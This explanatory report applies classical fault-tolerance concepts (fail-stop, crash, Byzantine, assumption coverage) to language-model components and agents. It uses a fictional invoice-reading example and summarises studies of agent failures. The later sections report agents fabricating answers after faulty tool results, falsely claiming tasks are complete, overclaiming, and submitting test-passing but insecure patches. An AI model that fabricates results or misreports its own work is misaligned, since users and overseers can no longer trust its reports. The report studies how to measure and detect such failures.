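# Fault models for language-model components: fail-stop versus silent semantic failure

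## What fault models are

A fault model is a stated assumption about how the parts of a system can fail and how many can fail at once. Engineers need one before they design any protection, because the protection depends on it. For example, a spare server that takes over when the main server stops responding protects against crashes, but it won't take over if the main server keeps responding with wrong numbers.

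The field of fault-tolerant computing grew up around processors, networks and aircraft computers. Engineers now face the same questions with language models, which take in text and generate text to follow it. A language-model component is a model inside a larger program, together with the code that prepares its input and passes on its output. An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. The model's output names an action, such as a search or a database write, and the program carries it out and includes the result in the model's next input.

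Suppose a company uses a model to read supplier invoices and write payment records. If the model service is down, the calling program gets an error or a timeout and can react. The record could also arrive on time and in the right format but with the wrong amount and no error signal, which is a silent semantic failure. The older vocabulary includes this kind of failure, though not under that name.

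### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to "failure", "error" and "fault", which are interchangeable in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a user receives departs from correct service (the "user" may be another program). An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error, since somebody has to decide afterwards what the cause was.

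Suppose the company also runs a program, with no model in it, that reads amounts from electronic invoices and treats every full stop in a number as a decimal point. This bug is a fault, and it lies dormant for years until a German supplier bills 1.250 euros, meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty. The invoice activates the fault, and the program holds 1.25 in memory, which is an error. If a clerk retypes the amount before the payment goes out, the error disappears and no failure follows. Otherwise the program passes 1.25 to the payment system, which is a failure.

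For the payment system, the same event is a fault, because it comes from outside and puts a wrong value into the system's state. So the chain starts again one level up, and a component's failure becomes a fault in whatever contains or uses it.

Avižienis and colleagues judge correctness by what the system is for rather than by its written specification, because the specification can be wrong or incomplete. A component can therefore meet its specification and still fail. They accept that, under this definition, people may dispute whether an output was a failure and may recognise it as one only from the damage it causes.

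### The classes of failure, from narrowest to widest

Researchers who design protocols for groups of processors usually sort failures into classes by how much misbehaviour each class allows. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) gives a standard ordering, in which each class includes all the classes above it in the table.

| Class | What the faulty component may do |
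|---|---|
| Fail-stop | Stop, and alert the other components that it has stopped |
| Crash | Halt or lose its internal state, with no guarantee of an alert |
| Omission | Miss a deadline or never begin a task, for instance by not sending a required message |
| Timing | Finish a task too early, too late or never |
| Incorrect computation | Return a wrong result although its inputs were correct |
| Authenticated Byzantine | Anything, except alter a signed message without detection |
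| Byzantine | Anything at all |

The literature calls the narrow classes "strong" and the wide ones "weak", and the terms are easy to mix up. They describe the strength of the assumption about a component. Assuming that it can fail only by stopping is a strong assumption.

Crash and fail-stop failures differ in whether others can detect them. Lecture notes from UNSW (the University of New South Wales) describe a crashed server as one that works correctly until it halts, and a fail-stop server as one that halts in a way its clients can detect. If clients can't detect the halt, a client waiting for a reply doesn't know whether the server has stopped or is just slow.

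The step from timing faults to incorrect computation is a bigger change. Barborak and colleagues point out that crashes, omissions and timing faults occur in the time domain, where a component with a clock and a deadline can detect them. Detecting a wrong value that arrives on schedule requires examining the data. Kangasharju's lecture slides, *Distributed Systems*, call this a "value failure", which is perhaps the plainest label for it.

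### What makes a processor fail-stop

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) introduced the idea of a fail-stop processor, which halts automatically in response to any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside. A processor that sends out one wrong number and then halts is not fail-stop.

A year later Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, broke the definition into three properties:

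- Halt on failure: the processor halts instead of making a wrong change of state that other processors could see.
- Failure status: any processor can detect that another has failed and therefore halted.
- Stable storage: part of the processor's storage survives every failure, and every other processor can read it.

Together these make recovery fairly simple. If a job needs N processors and must survive f failures, the designers install N + f fail-stop processors. When one halts, the others detect it, read its stable storage and divide its work among themselves. They don't need to check whether the stored data is nonsense, but programmers must save enough of it for another processor to pick up the task.

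Ordinary processors have none of the three properties. Schneider adds that most are not even good approximations, which he calls disappointing because so many published protocols assume fail-stop behaviour. That behaviour therefore has to be built, and most of his paper describes how.

His construction uses several ordinary processors to imitate one fail-stop processor. In the smallest version, two processors run the same program and three others each keep a copy of the stable storage, so a majority of the copies is still correct if one goes bad. Whenever the program writes to stable storage, the storage processors compare the two requests. If the requests match, the write goes ahead. If they differ, or one is missing, the storage processors record the failure in a variable that anyone can read and signal the two program processors to halt. Comparing only the writes is enough because the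 rest of the system can see what the program did only through stable storage.

The general version uses k + 1 processors to run the program and 2k + 1 to keep the storage. It is guaranteed to behave like a fail-stop processor only if at most k of its parts fail. In the small version, if both program processors fail and send the same wrong value, that value is stored. Schneider says that no finite amount of hardware removes this limit, since a finite number of failures could always disable the error detection.

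Fail-stop behavior is an engineered property that requires extra machines and holds only up to some number of failures. Avižienis and colleagues use the general term "fail-controlled" for systems designed to fail only in specified modes and only to an acceptable extent. They define a fail-stop system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, halts only, so they accept that some failures will not be halts.

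### Three distinctions

The ordering from fail-stop to Byzantine ranks faults on a single scale, which is convenient for proofs but mixes several questions. For instance, it treats timing faults as a kind of incorrect computation, on the grounds that a result can be wrong in its timing as well as its value. Avižienis and colleagues separate these questions by describing each failure from several viewpoints. One is the severity of its consequences, but three others matter more for choosing a protection.

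A service has a content failure when it delivers the wrong information and a timing failure when it delivers information too early or too late. When both the content and the timing are wrong, the service has either halted or become erratic, as when a faulty device babbles on a network.

Failures can also be signalled or unsignalled. A signalled failure comes with a warning to the user. A loud failure is one whose signal a program can read, such as an exception, a timeout or a refusal code. In this taxonomy, signals come from mechanisms that check the service, so whether a wrong output counts as signalled depends on both the component and the checks around it. The checks can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by giving no signal when a failure occurs.

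The remaining distinction applies when a component has two or more users. A failure is consistent if all users perceive the same incorrect service, and inconsistent if they perceive different things. In an inconsistent failure, some users may receive correct service.

The payment of 1.25 euros arrived on time, so it is a content failure rather than a timing failure. It is unsignalled because nothing reported an error, and it is consistent if the bank and the company's ledger both receive 1.25. A silent semantic failure is also an unsignalled content failure. Avižienis and colleagues, however, use "silent failure" to mean nearly the opposite, a component that delivers no output at all.

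### Two meanings of "Byzantine"

People use "Byzantine" in two senses, and the difference affects which remedies make sense.

A Byzantine component, in the broad sense of the term, may do anything. The idea goes back to SIFT, an aircraft-control computer of the 1970s. Earlier work on fault tolerance had concentrated on simple hardware faults, such as a wire stuck permanently at one or zero. In *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, Wensley and colleagues (1978) argued that this focus no longer suited the large integrated circuits of their day, which could fail in complex and subtle ways. They assumed nothing about how a unit would fail and distinguished only between failed and working units. According to Barborak and colleagues, the designers did this because they had to guarantee a degree of reliability, so they could ignore a behaviour only if they could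 prove it sufficiently improbable.

In the narrower sense, a failure is Byzantine when different observers see different symptoms. Avižienis and colleagues use the word this way, as the usual name for inconsistent failures. This sense fits the story behind the term, which Lamport and colleagues published in 1982. Several Byzantine generals surround an enemy and must all attack or all retreat, but some of them are traitors, and a traitor can send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. Sending different messages to different receivers in the same round of a protocol is called equivocation.

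A wrong value that everyone sees alike is Byzantine in the broad sense, since "anything" includes it, but not in the narrow sense. Barborak and colleagues make the same distinction when they rank incorrect computation below Byzantine faults because it looks the same to all outside observers. If the bank and the ledger both receive 1.25, comparing the two values will show only that they agree.

### How the fault model sets the number of replicas

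The effect of choosing one fault model over another is clearest in the number of machines a service needs. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) considers a service that runs as several identical copies, or replicas, on separate processors. The service is deterministic, so working replicas that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order produce the same outputs. The number of replicas needed to keep giving correct answers when up to t of them have failed depends on the fault model.

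If replicas are fail-stop, t + 1 are enough to tolerate t failures. After t failures, one replica is still running, and its output must be correct because a fail-stop replica never produces a wrong one. The client can take the first answer it gets. A read-only request can even go to a single working replica.

If replicas can return wrong values, the client cannot trust the first answer it receives and has to take a vote. Tolerating t faulty replicas then requires 2t + 1 replicas in total, so that t + 1 right answers can outvote t wrong ones.

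| Failures to survive (t) | Fail-stop replicas (t + 1) | Replicas with voting (2t + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

With t = 1 the reason for the extra machine is easy to see. Two replicas that disagree prove that something is wrong, but the client has no way to tell which of them to believe. A third settles it. (These counts cover voting on outputs. For processors to agree among themselves despite f equivocating members takes 3f + 1 of them when messages carry no signatures.)

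Schneider defends counting failures over using a statistical measure such as the mean time between failures, because a count makes explicit the assumption that no more than t components fail during the period of interest. The system works provided that this assumption holds. Designers still need reliability statistics to choose a sensible t.

The arithmetic also assumes that each failure affects at most one replica. Schneider relies on the physical and electrical separation of processors, which is reasonable for a burnt-out chip, but separation doesn't protect against a bug in the program that all the replicas run. Three copies of the invoice program would all read 1.250 as 1.25, and the vote would be unanimous. Avižienis and colleagues therefore recommend identical copies for independent hardware faults, but separately designed versions for design faults that reliably recur on the same input.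 When several components fail together from one shared cause, engineers call this a common-mode failure, and no value of t in the table protects against it.

Designers don't always assume the worst failures, mostly because tolerating them is expensive. Schneider, writing about processors in 1990, considered it prudent for life-critical systems to tolerate Byzantine failures but thought the fail-stop assumption sufficed for most applications. How well that advice applies depends on how closely the assumption matches the component. Assumption coverage measures this match as the probability that a component, when it fails, fails in a way the model allows.

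## Writing the fault model of one model component

A fault model for a single component fits on one page, and an engineer can write it in five steps:

1. Name the component's boundary.
2. State what correct output means.
3. List the ways in which the component can fail.
4. Mark each of them as signalled or unsignalled.
5. State what the rest of the system assumes about the component.

In the running example, a company uses a model to read supplier invoices and write payment records. Out of every 1,000 invoices, 10 fail loudly because the call times out, the model refuses, or it returns text that the program can't parse. Another 50 produce well-formed but wrong payment records, and the remaining 940 produce correct ones. These numbers are fictional and stay the same throughout the report.

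### Where the component ends

The engineer could define the component as the model alone, with text as its input and output, or as everything between the scanned invoice and the finished payment record, including the code that extracts the text, builds the prompt and parses the answer.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in one personal-assistant agent over eight weeks, including one that shows why the choice of fault model matters. A logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page (a web server's reply to a malformed request) into a cache. A downstream model read the cache and wrote an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible".

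With the tight boundary, the model didn't fail. It wrote fluent text about its input, as its training had taught it to do, and the input was bad. With the wide boundary, the component turned a logging bug into false news, which is a silent semantic failure. Wu prefers the wide view and traces all four fabrications in the collection to polluted input. (This is one system, and its operator and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent annotators. The cases show that such failures happen but not how common they are.)

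The wide boundary suits the invoice reader better too, because the payment system receives a record and never sees the model's text.

### Listing the failures and marking the signals

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen ways in which applications built on language models go wrong. The list is a useful reminder, but it mixes faults, which are causes such as an ambiguous prompt, with failures, which are results such as a wrong answer. The same fault can lead to different failures. If a long invoice loses its last page, the component might return a wrong total, leave out the bank account or refuse to answer. The fault model should list what comes out at the component's boundary, since the calling program can react only to that. The causes can go in a separate column.

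Vinay's descriptions also help with marking failures as silent or loud. Invented facts and records that have valid syntax but break a business rule pass to the next program with no error signal. When earlier text drops out of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), nothing reports the loss. A model that repeats the same step forever gives no signal of its own, but the failure becomes loud when the caller's timeout fires. A call to a tool that doesn't exist fails when the program tries to run it.

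The signals that web services already provide are not enough to detect semantic failures. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) points out that these failures often arrive with HTTP status code 200, which means that the request succeeded. *FailureAtlas* (2026) separates "infrastructure correctness", where the server is healthy and returns code 200, from "semantic correctness", where the model received the right context and gave a coherent response. Even the second test is too weak for invoices, because a record can be coherent and still have the wrong amount.

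A signal also has to reach a program or person that can act on it. In another of Wu's incidents, a component couldn't find a configuration file and ran without its filter for five days. It logged the problem, but nobody read the log entry. In a fault model, that failure is unsignalled because neither the calling program nor a person received a usable signal.

The parser can also determine whether a failure is loud or silent. One parser in Wu's system found each value by counting lines in steps of three, and the model occasionally left out a line. A strict parser would reject such an answer, making the failure loud, but one that only counts lines may take the next value from the wrong line and continue.

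In the older taxonomy, the 50 wrong invoice records are unsignalled content failures. David Powell, a dependability researcher at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, divides wrong values into "non-code" values, which count as signalled, and arbitrary ones, which don't (*Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, lecture slides, 2004). A non-code value lies outside the set of values that the receiver accepts, such as a payment record with letters where the amount should be. The receiver can reject it without knowing the right answer. The 50 wrong records all lie inside the set, so the receiver accepts them.

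### Whether a wrong answer is Byzantine

A silent semantic failure is Byzantine in the broad sense used in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026). That definition includes an agent that follows the protocol but answers wrongly because of internal errors, limited capability or uncertainty, since the other agents can't distinguish it from a hostile one. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) instead treats model errors as crash faults because they are "incorrect but not adversarial", but a crashed component normally returns nothing. "Incorrect computation", from the standard ordering of failure classes, fits better than either Byzantine or crash.

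Strictly, a single call to the invoice reader can't be Byzantine, because it gives one record to one caller. But if the payment program and the ledger program each make their own call, they may get different records, because model services commonly choose each piece of text partly at random. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, with an instruction to answer only if it knew the date, and gave three different wrong dates. In the same way, the bank could receive 1,250 euros and the ledger 1.25. To an observer comparing the two, this looks just like equivocation, even though there was no intent to deceive.

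Earlier work on distributed systems describes inconsistency that arises without intent. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, mention two processors that read a working clock just as it advances, so that one gets the old time and the other the new. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, give examples of Byzantine failures that engineers observed in real equipment.

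The company can easily remove the invoice reader's inconsistency by calling the model once, storing the record and having both programs read the stored copy. The programs then agree, but possibly on the wrong amount. Lamport and colleagues accept the same limit for their own solution, which guarantees that all processors use the same input value, although a faulty input device may still supply a meaningless one. Storing one copy also makes some errors harder to detect, because two conflicting records would have shown that something was wrong.

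### What the rest of the system may assume

The last step is the one that costs money. Powell introduced the idea of assumption coverage in a 1992 paper, *Failure Mode Assumptions and Assumption Coverage*, and his 2004 slides restate it as a formula. If X is the assumption, then:

P(system works) = P(system works, given X) × P(X is true of the real system) + ε

The designer controls the first factor, and a good proof can bring it to 1. The second factor is the coverage of the assumption. The small term ε covers the cases where X is false but the system still works. So a flawless proof from an assumption that holds 90% of the time justifies about 90% confidence in the system.

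A wider assumption about how components fail always has at least as much coverage as a narrower one, because each wider class of failure includes the narrower ones. Assuming that components can fail arbitrarily excludes nothing, so its coverage is 1, but it is expensive because it requires more replicas. Lamport and colleagues wrote that the only way to reduce this expense is to make assumptions about the type of failure. One example they give is assuming that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly, which they reject for systems that need extremely high reliability.

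Powell quantifies this tradeoff by comparing designs for a ten-hour mission, using computers that each fail once every five years on average. He varies p, the share of failures that are crashes. In his model, a single failure of any other kind causes a design that assumes only crashes to fail.

Consider two computers under the crash assumption against four under the arbitrary one. Each design should survive one failure. Some arithmetic with Powell's figures gives roughly these results:

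- If every failure is a crash (p = 1), the pair fails about once in 19 million missions and the group of four about once in 3 million. The pair does better because it has fewer parts that can break.
- If p falls below about 99.94%, the group of four does better.
- If p falls below 50%, the pair does worse than a single computer, since there are now two machines that can each send out a wrong value.

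The first result explains one of Powell's conclusions, that a more permissive fault model gives higher coverage but not necessarily a more dependable system. The second shows that a crash assumption that is right 99.9% of the time isn't good enough in this example.

A fault model that allows only crashes covers 10 of the invoice reader's 60 failures, or 17%. That figure is generous because it counts a refusal as a crash, although the service still answers the next request. A spare reader that takes over when the first one visibly fails could recover at most those 10 invoices, and the 50 wrong records would still go through.

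Fault tolerance matters only when the component fails, so the crash-only assumption should be checked against failures alone. The component fails on 60 of the 1,000 invoices, and 50 of those failures are silent, so the assumption is wrong for five out of six failures. Dividing by all 1,000 invoices makes this easy to miss, because the component either returns a correct record or fails loudly on 950 of them and so matches the assumption 95% of the time.

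Designers also tend to overestimate reliability. Driscoll, in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, complains that they dismiss a failure mode as "not credible" when its real probability is far greater than the requirements allow. Designers who use a language model have little excuse for that guess, since anyone can compare a few hundred outputs with the originals.

If coverage is too low, engineers can assume a wider range of failures or change the component so that it fails only in the ways already assumed. GUARDS, a computer architecture for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, allowed both. According to Powell, its designers assumed arbitrary failures when they had four units. With three they added authentication, and with two they assumed crashes and made the units check themselves. Adding a check to the invoice reader also changes how the component fails. Each wrong record that the check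 turns into an error is counted among the 10 errors instead of the 50 wrong records.

A fault model also needs a separate assumption about how many failures can happen at once. The two designs in Powell's comparison allow for only one failure at a time. Assuming any such limit looks unsafe for the invoice reader, because a new invoice layout from one supplier could make every record from that supplier wrong on the same day.

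### When "correct" has no complete specification

The figure of 60 failures depends on someone's judgment that 60 outputs were wrong. A clerk can easily check the currency or the invoice number against the page, but other fields are harder to judge. Suppose an invoice is for 1,250 euros, with a deposit of 300 euros already paid and a 2% discount for payment within ten days. The payment record has a single field called "amount". A sensible person might enter 1,250, or 950 after subtracting the deposit. With the discount, the amount could be 925 or 931, depending on whether the 2% is applied before or after the deposit is subtracted.

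Unless the company has a written rule, the right answer is whatever the accounts department decides. If the department changes its mind, some of the 50 wrong records become correct and some of the 940 correct ones become failures, even though the component's output is the same. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a fault in the specification. The specification faults they list include omissions, misinterpretations and unwarranted assumptions.

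Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's run passed or failed. It is trivial to write an oracle that detects crashes, but one that checks full correctness can be extremely hard to write, and sometimes only a person can judge whether a run was correct.

The same difficulty appears in "The Byzantine Generals Problem", which requires an algorithm to ensure that a few traitors can't lead the loyal generals into a bad plan. The paper calls this condition "hard to formalize", since it would require defining a bad plan, and doesn't attempt a definition. Instead, the generals combine their opinions by a robust method such as a majority vote. This is reasonable for a choice between attacking and retreating, where a near-even split means that neither option is clearly bad. But a majority vote among invoice readers can't determine what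 the company's policy on deposits is.

Human judgement needn't be arbitrary, though. Wu cites MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, whose annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sorting failures into types is a different task from deciding whether a payment is right, but the result suggests that people with shared definitions can be fairly consistent. The entry for correct output should therefore give the written rules where they exist and name the person who decides the rest. It should also cover input that has no right answer, such as an illegible scan. The correct output is then an error, and a plausible amount is a failure even if it happens to match the invoice.

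### The invoice reader's fault model

| Entry | Invoice reader (fictional figures) |
|---|---|
| Boundary | From the scanned invoice to the payment record, including text extraction, prompt, model call and parser |
| Correct output | Supplier, invoice number, currency and bank account match the page; the amount follows the company's written rule on deposits and discounts; an illegible scan produces an error |
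| Who decides unclear cases | A named person in the accounts department |
| Loud failures | Timeout, refusal, unparseable text: 10 in 1,000 invoices |
| Silent semantic failures | Valid record with, for example, a wrong amount, supplier or bank account: 50 in 1,000 invoices |
| Consistency | All users of one stored record see the same values; separate calls may return different ones |
| Failures at once | No upper limit; one new layout may affect every invoice from a supplier |
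| What the rest of the system assumes | Any record that arrives may be wrong in any field, with no signal |
| Assumption coverage | 60 of the 60 failures; a crash-only assumption would cover 10 |
| Outside this model | Invoices that someone has written to manipulate the model |

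## Measuring how many failures are silent

The fault model for the invoice reader includes 50 silent failures in every 1,000 invoices. That number is fictional, and a real company would have to measure its own. The error log contains only the 10 loud failures, so to count the silent ones, someone has to know the right answer independently and compare it with the output.

The simplest method is to draw a random sample of finished records and have a clerk check each one against the original invoice. If the component silently gets 5% of records wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 wrong records, though the number could easily be 8 or 22 by chance. The sample gives an estimate of how often the component fails in ordinary use. It is less useful for finding the causes, and a rare cause may not appear in it at all.

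Researchers therefore also use fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and recording what follows. A test of the invoice reader could go like this:

1. Take invoices with known totals and delete the last page of the extracted text, where the total is.
2. Let the reader process them and compare each record with the known total.
3. Run the same invoices with all their pages, as a baseline.

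Without the baseline, the company would blame the missing page for mistakes that the reader makes anyway.

The test gives the failure rate once the fault has occurred, not the rate in ordinary use. Suppose the text extraction loses a page on 1 invoice in 100, and the reader turns half of those invoices into plausible but wrong records. This fault then accounts for 5 of the 50 silent failures (these numbers are fictional too).

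Most of the experiments below put the fault into a tool, a program that the agent calls, such as a database or a web service. They measure whether the agent passes the tool's failure on. Measuring how often a model misreads a correct invoice needs a different kind of study.

*SSCBench* (2026) points out a gap in this method. Two runs can have the same injected fault and the same wrong answer, even though one agent later read a correct value that contradicted the fault and the other had no chance to read one. A careful test therefore records both how the run ended and what information reached the agent after the fault.

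### Faults with and without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared tool faults that produce an error message with one that doesn't. The agents worked on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services such as a file system, a travel-booking site and a trading platform. A layer of code between the agent and its tools caused one fault per trial, and every later call worked normally.

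Three of the faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) return an explicit error. In the remaining fault, "silent corruption", the call succeeds but the layer alters the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials across six models, with no fault in some of the trials. In 226 trials the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the tool in question, so the analysis covers the other 1,694. A separate model judged whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. Its input included the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether there had been a fault.

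| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result, with no fault | 26.8% |

Agents complained about 58.8% of wrong values, but they also complained about 26.8% of results that had nothing wrong with them, so some of the complaints about wrong values were probably luck. If stray complaints are equally common for correct and wrong values, a rough estimate of the share of wrong values that agents detected is (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%. The same correction gives about 88% for explicit errors.

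The results for the three kinds of explicit error were within a point of one another, although each kind calls for a different reaction (retry, find another tool, rewrite the call). This suggests that agents react more to the error message than to what has gone wrong. To spot a wrong value, an agent has to make a comparison, for example between the fuel level and the size of the tank.

The figure for wrong values is fairly uncertain. With only 24 tasks, its 95% confidence interval runs from 45.7% to 71.2%. The judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of the trials that both coded, and an agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it counts as having missed it. Kraishan also added a prompt line asking two Claude models to check every result, but their detection of wrong values didn't improve (60.6% before, 59.6% after).

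Kraishan also compared the final state of the simulated services with the state after a fault-free run. Corrupted values made no more difference than the ordinary variation between two runs of the same task. But if an agent only reads a wrong value and repeats it to the user, the database doesn't change, so a test that inspects only the database would miss this silent failure.

*AgentCheck* (2026), which also changes the tools' responses, found a similar gap with other agents and tasks. Its five agent set-ups passed on average between 8.6 and 10 tests out of 10 when a tool failed to execute, but between 4.2 and 5.2 when the tool returned bad data.

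### What ends up in the final answer

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) graded agents' final answers, because an agent can notice a problem and still give the user a wrong answer, or miss the problem and get the answer right by another route. The study built 30 tasks with real files and databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Four agents produced 2,100 runs with an injected fault.

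A grading model compared each answer with the known right one and sorted it into one of three groups. A correct answer has the right result, even if the agent reached it indirectly. A fabricated answer states wrong or unsupported values as fact. In an honest failure, the agent reports that it couldn't get the data, or gives no result.

These categories are deliberately coarse. When two models sorted a sample of runs into finer types of behaviour, such as retry loops or drifting from the goal, their labels matched on only 67%, compared with 94% for the three outcomes.

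| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the one needed for a fault model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 were correct about equally often, but half of Haiku's failures were silent, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's. An engineer who compared only their accuracy would miss this difference.

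The type of fault mattered even more than the model. When a tool returned truncated data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. In one of these runs, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. When the operating system refused permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication.

The figure for truncated data is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the truncation changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. However, all of these rates may include wrong answers that the agent would have given without a fault. The researchers did make fault-free runs, but they don't subtract a baseline from the rates.

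### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues explain the difference between truncated data and refused permission by a mechanism they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying the call or mentioning a problem, and then bases its answer on that data. This can happen with a truncated table because it still looks like a table, whereas a permission error doesn't look like data.

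Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. These rates don't support the competing explanation that agents fabricate after many failed retries, once their context has filled with misleading material.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. A truncated result never fails visibly, so all the runs with truncated data are in the low-retry group, and they would raise its fabrication rate whether or not retrying helps. The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated the call that had returned damaged data. In 554 of 609 such runs, the agent repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more often helps.

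A separate experiment gives better evidence because it kept the tool, the task and the moment of the fault the same and changed only what the tool returned. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty but valid result, and 16.0% with a plain refusal. The contrast was 25% against zero for DeepSeek-V4, but only 37% against 33% for the smallest Llama model. That model seems to fabricate almost regardless of what the tool returns, so silent ingestion explains little of its behaviour.

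*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response reported the failure.

An honest failure can still be silent to software. A person understands "I could not open the file", but a payment program that expects a record needs a signal it can read. In the same experiments, adding one sentence to the prompt to name a failure state cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold and produced a fixed marker in the output that ordinary code can search for.

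### Whether reasoning helps

The two main studies seem to disagree about the effect of reasoning. Kraishan paired each of three reasoning models, which think before they answer, with an ordinary model from the same family. On trials with a fault, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally well.

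When Kaynar and colleagues removed chain of thought, the reasoning an agent writes out before it acts, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

Both results can be true, because the experiments changed different things. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning. In Kraishan's study, the prompt told all the models to work step by step, so the ordinary ones probably wrote some reasoning too, which would make the study a comparison of less reasoning with more.

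The outcomes measured also differ. Kraishan's judge looked at what the agent wrote right after the faulty result. A reasoning model may deal with the fault in its thinking phase without mentioning it afterwards, so the judge could miss this. Grading the final answer avoids the problem.

Removing the written reasoning left the share of correct answers practically unchanged (45.6% with it, 45.5% without), so honest failures must have dropped from 37.1% to about 29%. After a fault, reasoning made the agents more likely to admit that they didn't have the right answer, but it didn't help them find it.

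The 8.3-point rise is the firmer result, because fabrication rose in all four models and with every type of fault. The evidence that reasoning models notice less comes from only three pairs of models, with gaps of 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. Claude's gap was no longer significant in an analysis of all its fault trials, and DeepSeek's could be chance. The comparison also includes faults with an error message, so it doesn't isolate the silent ones. It is still a reason not to buy a reasoning model expecting it to check its tools.

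### Errors that start in the model

A model can also fail when every tool works. To count these failures, researchers run the agent without injecting faults and compare what it claims with what it did.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for an agent that reports a task as complete when the state of the system shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that give an explicit completion signal. Typically the agent had read some data, changed nothing and reported that it was done. Models acting as judges were easily misled because they took the confident closing message as evidence, but checking the database was a reliable way to tell whether the task had been done.

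*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) checks agents' reports against their tool records. It notes that developers now look for false completion claims too, and that Anthropic's published safety reports on its Claude 5 models include a score for them.

In programming, the usual error signal is a failed test, but a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks on tasks that required secure code. In 252 of 1,030 valid runs, the patch passed the functional checks but looked suspicious in a security analysis. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures. In one task, an agent was supposed to stop outsiders from running commands on the machine. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place, and the tests passed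 because they used only harmless inputs.

Dividing 170 by 1,030 gives about 17%, but this isn't a general failure rate because the researchers picked many of the tasks to find more examples of patterns they had already seen, and every framework ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Nobody manually reviewed the patches that the security analysis didn't flag, so there may have been more failures. Of the 170, 107 came from tasks on which at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness. This looks like a common-mode failure, which a second agent might also miss, though the study can't separate the effect of the shared model from that of the shared tasks and prompts.

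In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had already sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into the 14 types of the MAST taxonomy. They studied runs that missed the task's objective, while Bai and colleagues started from runs that looked successful.

Researchers can also inject mistakes deliberately. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) inserted a wrong but valid argument into a tool call and compared each such run with a clean run of the same task. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into groups of cooperating agents. To imitate a hallucination, they intercepted one agent's message and replaced a fact with a plausible falsehood before the next agent received it.

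They then took the tasks that each group had solved without faults and counted how many it still solved with them. After an injected hallucination, MetaGPT, a group of agents that write software in sequence, still solved 45% of these tasks when running on GPT-5 and 23% on DeepSeek-V3. A badly formatted tool call causes an immediate error, and groups that passed this error back to the agent still solved more than 90%. Each task ran only once per condition, so some of the tasks that failed with a fault might also have failed on a second run without one.

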